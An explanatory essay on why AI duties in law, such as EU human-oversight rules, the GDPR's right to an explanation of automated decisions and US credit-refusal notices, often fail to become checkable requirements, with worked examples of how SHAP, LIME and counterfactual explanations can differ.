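# Why AI principles written into law often fail to become working requirements

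## What turns a legal principle into a requirement that can be checked

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, which include those for uses such as hiring and lending, so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Many recent AI laws similarly require that a system be fair, or that its operator explain its decisions or manage its risks, without specifying which acts would satisfy the duty.

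Suppose a company ranks job applicants with software. A recruiter sees each applicant's score and can overrule it with a click, which she did 4 times in 9,000 cases last year. An inspector could establish all of this and still be unable to tell whether the company obeyed the law. The software may be very good, or the recruiter may have stopped looking at the scores. The law requires the software to be "effectively overseen", but that phrase doesn't specify how long she should spend on each applicant, or whether anyone should slip wrong scores into her queue to see if she catches them. An inspector could check another duty in the same article by counting. With exceptions for some police and border work, at least two competent people must separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a match from a face-recognition camera, before anyone acts on it.

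Effective oversight is a *principle*, a legal duty that names a goal or quality without specifying what act or result satisfies it. The two-person check is an *operational requirement*, which is specific enough for an outsider with the right evidence to tell whether the company met it. Companies can respond to either with *box-ticking*, which is compliance that produces the required document or step but changes no decision or system. For example, two officers who approve every match within a second of seeing it are following the procedure without protecting anyone.

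### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a version of this distinction between rules and standards. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, is set before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or regulator decides whether a particular driver was careful enough. A principle in an AI law is a standard in the lawyers' sense, unlike the technical standards that engineers write, which are often closer to rules.

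Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked when each is cheaper. A rule usually costs more to write, because the legislator has to determine the right conduct in advance. A standard costs more each time somebody uses it, because the people under it must work out, often with a lawyer, what it would mean for them, and a judge must later do the same for past conduct. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can learn at little expense what it demands, so a rule tends to shape conduct more than a standard whose content is decided only afterwards.

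The choice between a precise rule and a vague duty therefore depends heavily on how often the law will be applied. Suppose a rule costs a regulator €2 million more to prepare than a vague duty but saves each company €20,000 in legal advice. The rule breaks even at the hundredth company. By this calculation, the law on refusing credit, which lenders apply millions of times a year, should consist mostly of rules, while a vague duty looks cheaper for the few companies that train the most capable AI models. This assumes, however, that someone eventually decides what the vague duty requires. Courts can do so for careless driving because they see cases every week, but a duty to prevent rare disasters may not reach a court for decades, and then only after a disaster. The calculation also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. In AI, often only the company knows, and a vague duty lets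 it use that knowledge to its advantage.

Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, two things people easily confuse. A tax code consists largely of rules and is notoriously complex, while a judge can apply a standard using one crude test. Adding paragraphs to a principle does not make it checkable if each new paragraph leaves its own content to be decided later.

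### Who fills in a vague duty

When a legislature leaves a duty vague, somebody else has to decide what it means, and the result depends a good deal on who decides first. A regulator usually writes guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, publishes a guideline of more than thirty pages on the EU's oversight article, which is about one page long. Such guidance can be concrete and come early, but it often does not bind a court. A court decides one dispute at a time, after the harm, on the evidence that the two sides could afford to bring. Standards bodies, whose committees draw heavily on engineers from the industry, produce test methods and documentation formats. They do well with what engineers can measure and less well with questions such as how much difference in error rates between groups the public should tolerate.

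Companies usually act first, because they have to be ready on the day the law takes effect. They tend to write a policy, appoint a responsible officer, set up a training course and keep a file. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI governance inside companies, draws on the legal scholar Ari Waldman's work on privacy law. Waldman found that ambiguous statutes and rules about process let corporate lawyers and compliance staff define what the law meant. Regulators with no specific requirements to enforce then increasingly accepted the companies' structures as evidence of compliance.

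### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American employment law, gives the fullest account of how a company's own interpretation of a law becomes the legal standard. CASBS's *Working law*, a Stanford research centre's summary of her 2016 book, starts with the puzzle that virtually every American company has an antidiscrimination policy, yet women and minorities remain under-represented, especially in senior jobs.

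The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and its companion statutes forbid discrimination but prescribe no particular office or procedure. In Edelman's account, employers were unsure what would satisfy a court, so they set up structures a court could see, such as equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These spread from firm to firm until they were normal. Employment lawyers assured clients that the structures would protect them and then argued the same to judges, who came to treat the existence of a policy as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this legal endogeneity because the content of the law comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern. Compliance is symbolic when the structures display attention to the law but have little effect on what happens at work.

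*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) tested the account on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to examine who benefited. Trained law students recorded every structure to which a judge deferred, meaning that the judge counted it in the employer's favour without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In the district courts, 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s contained at least one such structure; by 1999 the figure was over 35 per cent. With each structure to which the judge deferred, other things equal, the employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds, nearly as much as the fall of about 70 per cent with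 each structure that the judge had examined and found adequate.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer pointed to its harassment policy, which required her to complain first to that same supervisor and gave no guarantee against retaliation. Both features went against guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator. The court dismissed the guidelines as non-binding, said that "any reasonable policy will do", and ruled for the employer.

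Other judges examined employers' policies more closely. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), an employer defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its policy against nepotism, since her husband also worked there. She won after the court looked at how the company had applied the policy. The company had made exceptions for many men whose wives worked there, and nobody had mentioned the policy to her until she filed her complaint.

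Krieger and colleagues concede that some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards, since written opinions cannot show how a judge actually reached a decision. They doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because the effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise lean towards employees, and it persisted in a type of ruling where the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour. In either case, a company deciding how much to spend on a grievance procedure learns that a weak one may protect it.

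Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agreements with goals and timetables for hiring and promotion raised the number of women and minority managers. The government could enforce these agreements. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that managers do not always do harm when they reshape the law.

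All of this evidence comes from American workplaces in the last century, so applying it to AI is an inference. *Minimum Viable Ethics* makes that inference and concludes that AI policy is subject to the same process. *When Organizations Rule* gives it some support, finding that judges deferred most where employees lacked clout and where the legal theory depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. A rejected applicant who challenges a ranking model is in much the same position.

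### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors also work under very broad principles, but those principles have some influence on what they do. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, asked whether the same could happen in AI. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on a set close to the four classic principles of medical ethics.

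He thought it unlikely. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. A private AI company's main duty is to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long record of what good and bad practice look like, including the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978, which followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. Ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents have turned the principles into hospital policy, so a doctor treating a patient rarely has to reason from the principles themselves. A doctor can also lose her licence, whereas someone expelled from a professional body for computing can generally go on working.

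Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which merely having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them.

Mittelstadt was mostly criticizing voluntary codes. A statute fixes part of their weakness because it can lead to fines and lawsuits, but it does not by itself provide a method for turning principles into technical requirements. Two engineers who agree that a system should be "fair" can hold different, sincere and defensible views of fairness and build different systems from them. Mittelstadt argues that each step from principle to norm to technical requirement needs its own justification. If the legislature does not take those steps, developers will take them as they see fit, under the commercial pressures he describes.

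### The case for flexible law

Precise rules have faults too. With a speed limit of 50, a careful driver can be fined for exceeding it on an empty road, while someone driving at 49 in fog is within the limit. Rules also go out of date when a technology changes quickly. A law that named a particular test of an AI model's dangerous abilities could keep companies running that test long after researchers had built better ones. A principle still applies after the technology changes, and a company that finds a better method of oversight can adopt it without waiting for an amendment.

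*From Principles to Rules* (2024) makes this case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It grants that specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce. But rules can encourage box-ticking, and a regulator who does not yet know which conduct would reduce the risk will struggle to write good ones. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee developers' compliance, urgently building up the regulator's capacity, and probably moving towards rules over time.

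The argument is good, and it depends mostly on the middle of that sequence. A legislature can enact a principle quickly, but close oversight requires skilled inspectors with the legal power to look inside companies, year after year. If the legislature stops after the vote, companies are left to interpret the principle for themselves.

Lawmakers can also specify a result and leave the method open. If a law requires a car to stop within a stated distance from a stated speed, the manufacturer can use any brakes, including ones not yet invented, and an inspector can check compliance by measuring the stopping distance. For AI, this works only where somebody knows how to measure the result. Much of the dispute about qualities such as fairness or effective oversight is over how to measure them.

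### Six questions to ask of any duty

Asking six questions about a legal duty shows how much of it an outsider could check. For a speed limit on a town road, all six have answers.

| Question | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The driver |
| On what trigger? | Driving on a road where the limit applies |
| What must that person do or achieve? | Stay at or below 50 km/h |
| What evidence remains? | A camera image with the time, place and measured speed, and records showing that the device was accurate |
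| Who checks it, and with what access? | The police, who can measure any passing car without the driver's permission |
| What follows from failure? | A fine, and in many countries the loss of the licence after repeated offences |

If the law replaced the limit with a duty to drive with due care, the third answer would become vague, but most of the others would hardly change. The duty would still fall on the driver, the police would still enforce it, and penalties would still apply. Courts have also tried so many careless drivers that a lawyer can often predict the verdict. A principle can therefore work when the other answers are strong enough to keep producing decided cases.

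Evidence and access are easy to get when enforcing a speed limit, because anyone can see a car and the police make their own record of its speed. An AI system's test results, logs and records of how often people overruled it are usually held on a company's own machines. Unless the law requires the company to keep them and gives someone outside it the right to see them, an inspector would have to rely on what the company says, even if the duty were as exact as a speed limit.

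## Europe's right to an explanation of automated decisions

When a computer turns someone down for a loan or a job, that person usually sees even less of the company's records than an inspector would. People in the European Union have been able to ask for an explanation since 25 May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The regulation covers almost every organisation that handles personal data. An organisation that lets a machine make important decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, six years and nine months after the regulation began to apply, the EU's highest court ruled on what a company must provide under that phrase.

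### The duty in the text

The phrase appears in three articles. Article 13 requires a company to inform people when it collects data from them, and Article 14 requires the same when the company gets the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency. The company has usually made no decision at that point, so it can only describe how its system works in general. Article 15 lets a person ask at any time what a company does with her data, including after a refusal, and the company normally has a month to answer.

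All three articles refer to the automated decisions described in Article 22. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan would normally qualify. A decision falls outside the article if a person plays a real part in it, though how large that part must be is disputed. A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

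None of these articles uses the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, which repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles, where the EU's legislators give their reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

### Whether the right existed

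Legal scholars argued about that placement for years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) stated in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. They added that even a binding right would help only people who had received a negative, fully automated decision with serious effects. They also thought companies would resist it, because describing an algorithm may reveal trade secrets or other people's data and show applicants how to game the system. In the same year, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued in an article that a "right to legibility" of automated decisions does exist.

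Those who find a right to an explanation in the GDPR rely heavily on the right to contest a decision. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) sets out their argument that a person cannot contest a decision without any idea of what it was based on. Article 22 must therefore oblige the company to make the decision understandable to some extent, whatever the status of the recital. On this view, a company that gives as little information as possible also breaks the regulation's general duties of fairness and transparency. France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into their national laws while scholars still disagreed about the GDPR.

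The argument from the right to contest a decision is more persuasive, because an applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused her can do little more than ask it to reconsider. But the argument establishes only the purpose of the information. Even a company that accepts it must still decide what to write in its letter to the applicant. State and colleagues point out that neither the regulation nor the official guidance specifies the content or form of an explanation.

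That guidance came from the Article 29 Working Party, the body through which Europe's data protection authorities then coordinated their views. It recommended that companies tell people which categories of data they use and why, how they build any profile, and how the profile is used in the decision. In its example of a rejected loan, a bank that relies on a credit score must be able to explain the score and the rationale. The bank also says that scoring "helps them make fair and responsible lending decisions" and that it regularly tests its methods for bias, but it could send both statements unchanged to every applicant it rejects.

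### What people received when they asked

Few researchers have checked what companies send people who ask for an explanation. In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for empirical work on EU data protection law published between 1995 and March 2022 and found 380 papers before screening. They criticise official evaluations for making little use of such work. When the European Commission declared the GDPR an overall success after two years, it relied on a survey of how many people had heard of the law and on counts of the authorities' actions. Neither measure shows whether people who asked for an explanation received one.

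In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (2020), Dexe, Ledendal and Franke had customers of seven Swedish home insurers ask how the insurers set their premiums. Some insurers listed factors, while others gave examples or described the calculation. Each had worked out for itself what the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" meant.

Most other studies concern the more basic right, also in Article 15, to a copy of one's data. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) compared what two long-standing users received from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp in November 2018 and November 2023. None of the seven services met every requirement. Amazon sent one user 15,906 files in 212 folders, with no main page to guide the reader. Its 2023 response also contained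 44 new files of data from 2018 or earlier, which suggests the 2018 response was incomplete. Microsoft sent a single file on product use and left out basic account data. WhatsApp did best, with six short pages that anyone could read in a browser.

Two smaller studies that Pöhn and Gruschka summarise had similar results. In one, ten participants filed four or five requests each, and the researchers reported breaches of the law and poor answers. In the other, 13 households wrote to their loyalty-card schemes, and the researchers concluded that the schemes needed to give more detail to avoid mistrust.

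These samples are tiny, and a copy of someone's data differs from a reason for a refusal. But the copy should be much easier to provide, because the company only has to find the data and send it, while a reason requires it to interpret its own model. After five years, some of the world's largest technology companies were still getting the easier task partly wrong. Amazon's files also show how a company can make information hard to find by sending all of it.

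### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to pay their debts, and banks use these scores when deciding whether to lend. This arrangement left a gap in the regulation. If only the bank counted as making the decision, it had to explain the score to the applicant without knowing how it was calculated. The agency knew, but could argue that it owed no explanation because it had not made the decision.

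According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if somebody else "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The credit agency then has to answer for its own score. How strongly a lender must draw on the score is another question of degree, and the ruling did not settle how much an agency has to tell the people it scores.

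The right to an explanation came up in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-checking company, had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved in the assessment. The company cited trade secrecy and gave only limited information.

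According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide meaningful information, and the Federal Administrative Court agreed. The company still provided nothing more, so the customer asked the Administrative Court in Vienna to enforce the decision. The judgment that the company had broken the law was final, but the judges in Vienna could not tell what it had to do to comply, so they referred the question to the Court of Justice.

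On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a person is entitled to an explanation of how a company reached an automated decision about her, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The right that scholars had disputed therefore exists, and it rests on Article 15. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It might do this by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Arthur Cox notes that a detailed account of every step in the calculation would also fail, because the information has to be concise and easy to understand. The company may also have to show her the credit profile it generated about her.

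A company can no longer withhold an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the EU added that national law may not bar access in general whenever a trade secret is at stake.

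| Question | The text from 2018 | After the rulings of 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The organisation that takes the decision | Also a credit agency, if a lender draws strongly on its score |
| On what trigger? | Obtaining the data, or a request from the person | The same |
| What must it do or achieve? | Give "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Describe which of her data it used and how, in terms she can understand |
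| What evidence remains? | The company must be able to demonstrate compliance, but the regulation prescribes no record of each decision | The same |
| Who checks it, and with what access? | A data protection authority or a court, usually after a complaint | The authority or court must also receive any material the company calls secret |
| What follows from failure? | An order, or a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

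After the ruling, an outside official can check whether the company's letter names the data behind the refusal, and a letter that gives only a formula clearly fails. Kaplow's argument for vague duties assumes that a court will eventually define them, but here that depended on a customer who was willing to fight through several authorities and courts over €10 a month. The wait was even longer counting from the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, which already gave people a right to know the "logic involved" in automated decisions.

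### Several correct reasons for one refusal

A bank that tries in good faith to obey the ruling may not know why a modern machine-learning model refused a particular applicant. Such a model can combine dozens or hundreds of facts about a person in ways that nobody can follow directly. Engineers therefore often use *post-hoc* explanation methods, which examine the model from outside after it has produced its result. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each fact contributed to that result.

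A simple invented example shows the difficulty. A bank awards two points for every €1,000 of annual income and five points for every year in the current job, and it lends to anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant who earns €30,000 and started her job two years ago scores 70, so the bank refuses her a loan.

SHAP takes the difference between her score and a comparison score, which somebody has to choose, and divides it among the facts about her. With a formula as simple as this one, each fact's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average in the comparison group.

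| Comparison group | Average income | Average years in job | Average score | Points she loses through income | Points she loses through time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the bank's customers | €34,000 | 10 | 118 | 8 | 40 |
| Successful applicants of her age | €44,000 | 3 | 103 | 28 | 5 |

The applicant failed mainly because of her short time in her job when compared with all customers, but mainly because of her low income when compared with successful applicants of her own age. Both explanations are arithmetically correct and describe the same model, and the bank can send her whichever it prefers. LIME requires a different choice, which is how much to vary the applicant's data. It makes many slightly altered copies of the data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. If the model is complicated, the formula can change depending on how much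 the copies are allowed to differ from the original.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the freedom to choose among several defensible explanations makes post-hoc methods unsuitable for the law's purposes. The paper distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, a company that builds software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand the software's mistakes, so it looks for the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, a bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation against it, for instance to show discrimination. The bank therefore has an incentive to choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge, and outsiders cannot easily detect that it has done so. Most technical research assumes a cooperative setting,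 while the law is mainly concerned with adversarial ones.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that having an examiner test the explanations would achieve much. At best, the examiner could confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision. In most cases, they argue, an examiner would do better to test the decisions themselves, for example by submitting the same application with a different sex or postcode. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave companies discretion over explanations would have to ban opaque models and require ones that people can interpret directly.

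The argument is convincing about weights, meaning which fact mattered most. It is weaker against the other half of the Court's requirement, which concerns the data the company used. If the bank's records show an unpaid bill that belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can find the error in a plain list of the data, whatever comparison group is chosen. For people harmed by a wrong entry, this list may be the most useful part of the letter.

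Counterfactual explanations avoid part of the problem. The company tells a person which facts led to the model's result, and what different values for those facts would have changed it if everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed these explanations for the GDPR, give the example of a person who is told that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough.

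The applicant in the example above needs 30 more points. She would have got the loan with €15,000 more income, with six more years in her job, or with €10,000 more and two more years. None of these statements depends on a comparison group, and anyone with access to the model can check each one by changing her figures and running it again. The bank doesn't have to publish its formula, so it has less reason to claim trade secrecy. The Court's suggestion that companies describe how a change in the data would have altered the result is close to this method.

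The bank still chooses which counterfactual to send, however, and Bordt and colleagues criticise this method too. If the applicant would have got the loan with either a higher income or a different postcode, a letter that mentioned only income would be true but would hide the effect of the postcode, the fact most worth contesting. Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals can be true at once, and they suggest giving people several different ones. Their ideal counterfactual makes the smallest change, but someone must then decide how many euros equal a year in a job, and they leave that open. Legislators could specify how many counterfactuals a company must provide and which facts they must cover, but the GDPR does neither.

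A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. The applicant might reach €45,000 by changing employers, which would cut her years in the job to zero. She would then score 90, and the bank would refuse her again.

State and colleagues showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for a credit decision designed for the study, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and their answers did not support the conclusion that any one method of explanation complied with the GDPR. They tended to judge an explanation by whether it would help people exercise their rights. The sample is too small to represent the legal profession, but if legal experts struggle with these explanations, customers who are refused credit will probably do no better.

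### Article 22 under revision

Article 22 still had its original wording in early December 2026, but the EU was negotiating a change. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first draft in the Council of the EU appeared to drop the change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. A narrower version returned in April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the compromise, presents this version as keeping the prohibition while clarifying when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract.

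The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, would not prevent a company from automating a decision merely because a human could take it. A bank whose staff used to decide on loans by hand can hardly argue that it needs a machine to do so, but under the proposal it would no longer have to. A company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. This clarification could let more companies rely on the contract exception, and more of their customers would then depend on the right to contest a decision and on the information they need to do so.

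The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides cannot start negotiating the final text until it does.

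## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, a duty much narrower than Europe's. Congress added it in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The details are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains. Lenders call the letter to a refused applicant an adverse action notice.

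*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two purposes for US lenders' duty to explain credit refusals. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal should be less inclined to base it on race or sex. Applicants who know the reason can improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records.

### What the lender must send

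The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must write to her and either give "specific" reasons or offer to supply them if she asks within 60 days. These must be the principal reasons, and the lender can't just cite its internal policies or say her score was too low.

The duty to give reasons applies whether software or a loan officer made the decision, so there is no need to argue about how large a part a person played, as there is under the GDPR. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the loan officer's review.

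Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

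### From a scorecard to a notice

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard, a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant. Applicants can get up to 60 points for using little of their credit card limits, up to 50 for a long credit history and up to 25 for few recent credit applications. The lender approves anyone with at least 85 of the 135 possible points. An applicant who scores 15, 30 and 20 has 65 points, so the lender refuses her.

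The simplest way to find the reasons is to subtract her points for each factor from the maximum, which gives shortfalls of 45, 20 and 5. The notice would then list "proportion of credit card limits in use" first and "length of credit history" second. The lender could reasonably leave out recent applications, because full marks there would have raised her total only to 70.

The two methods named in the commentary compare the applicant's scores with averages instead of the maximum. One uses the averages for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the averages for all applicants. The averages in this table are invented.

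| Factor | Her points | Shortfall from the maximum | Shortfall from those who narrowly passed | Shortfall from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 15 | 45 (maximum 60) | 23 (average 38) | 27 (average 42) |
| Length of history | 30 | 20 (maximum 50) | None (average 28) | 6 (average 36) |
| Recent applications | 20 | 5 (maximum 25) | 2 (average 22) | None (average 19) |

Card use comes first in every column. Length of history comes second when the lender compares her with the maximum or with all applicants, but it drops out when the comparison is with people who narrowly passed, because she has slightly more points for it than they do. An American lender therefore has some of the freedom a European one has to choose a comparison group. The commentary limits that freedom by naming two groups and accepting another method only if its results are "substantially similar" to those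 of either. Subtracting from the maximum would probably pass here, since it gives the same top two factors as the comparison with all applicants.

The official interpretation suggesting these two methods dates from 1985, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). An examiner who has the scorecard and the averages can check a notice by repeating the subtraction.

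### Why the notices became routine

| Question | Regulation B |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The lender |
| On what trigger? | Refusing credit, closing an account or worsening its terms, with some exceptions |
| What must it do or achieve? | Send a notice within 30 days, with the specific principal reasons or an offer to supply them |
| What evidence remains? | The notice and the application records that the lender must retain |
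| Who checks it, and with what access? | Bank examiners, who can read the files without waiting for a complaint; other federal and state authorities; courts |
| What follows from failure? | Action by a regulator, or a lawsuit by the applicant |

A lender knows when it has refused someone, so it can send the notice as part of its ordinary process. The notice must name the federal agency responsible for that lender, so applicants know where to complain. Applicants also have five years to sue, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The CFPB enforces the law against banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and other bank regulators cover the smaller ones.

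Lenders also get legal protection for following the details. Regulation B comes with sample forms, and under the appendix that CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender that properly uses the right one has met its duty to state reasons. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* adds that following the commentary in good faith protects a lender from civil liability. Lenders could copy the regulator's form, though they still had to put the true reasons on it, whereas the employers in Edelman's account had to guess which structures would satisfy a judge. It is hard to say how much the deadline, forms, inspections and liability each contributed, because they work together.

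### Generic reasons

The form also makes it easy to give a poor reason. It lists 23 reasons and leaves one open for the lender to fill in, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A lender whose software uses facts that the list was not written to cover may be tempted to tick the closest reason.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that giving vague reasons breaks the law. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender believes that people in that profession earn less. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods he bought, not just "purchasing history". The circular cites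 a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a card company, CompuCredit, had reduced limits for customers who used pawn shops and night clubs, a reason that customers would be unlikely to guess from the words "purchasing history".

### Accurate reasons that do not help

Direct evidence on whether applicants understand the notices or act on them is hard to find. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes a debate over whether the notices work, in which some analysts argue that applicants can rarely act on them.

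In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested part of that argument on models instead of people. They trained credit models on public data and used the post-hoc methods SHAP and LIME to produce up to four reasons for each refused applicant. They then checked whether the applicant could have won approval by changing any one of the listed facts, within limits such as being unable to change her age.

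One of the study's datasets, from the American credit-scoring company FICO, covered 5,842 people. Under a simple statistical model, 41.0 per cent of refused applicants could have won approval by changing one fact, and 36.8 per cent would have had to change at least two. The other 22.2 per cent could not have won approval through any change that the study allowed. The study also tested SHAP and LIME, two methods of explaining a model's decisions. For 77.3 per cent of refused applicants, SHAP's reasons included no fact that would have won approval if changed alone. For LIME, the figure was 92.7 per cent.

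Much of that failure comes from the model, because some applicants need two changes to be approved and no list of reasons could give them a single sufficient one. Among applicants for whom one change was enough, SHAP listed at least one such change for about 55 per cent and LIME for about 18 per cent. The results also depend on the data. In a larger dataset of 120,268 people, SHAP's reasons included no single sufficient change for 46.8 per cent. The researchers simulated the notices using models they had built, so these figures can't be taken as rates for real lenders.

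In a more complex model, one applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 would have had to earn at least $581 less to be approved on a change in income alone. Another, who was using 99 per cent of his available credit, would have been approved at 66 per cent but refused at 55. A notice that listed "income" or "credit utilisation" would be accurate in these cases, but most people who acted on it would still be refused. Regulation B does not require the lender to say in which direction a fact should change, or by how much.

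Cheon and colleagues propose listing the changes most likely to win the applicant approval. That list would help her plan, but it could conflict with the rule against leaving out a principal reason. If the model lowered her score because of her age, she can't change that, but she needs to know it to challenge the refusal as discrimination. A law meant to serve both purposes might need two lists, one of the facts that counted most and another of the changes that would help.

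### Models without separate points

The commentary's two methods work on a scorecard because each factor has its own points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so a lender has to decide how to divide the result among them.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a way to choose the reasons given for a refusal. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It replaces her facts with the profile's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each replacement changes her score. The facts with the largest averages become the reasons on the notice.

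Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. A short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Yet the applicant could lower her score by the full 4 if she reduced her card use, which is more than she would gain by fixing either listed problem. If the card balance in her file were wrong, she would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

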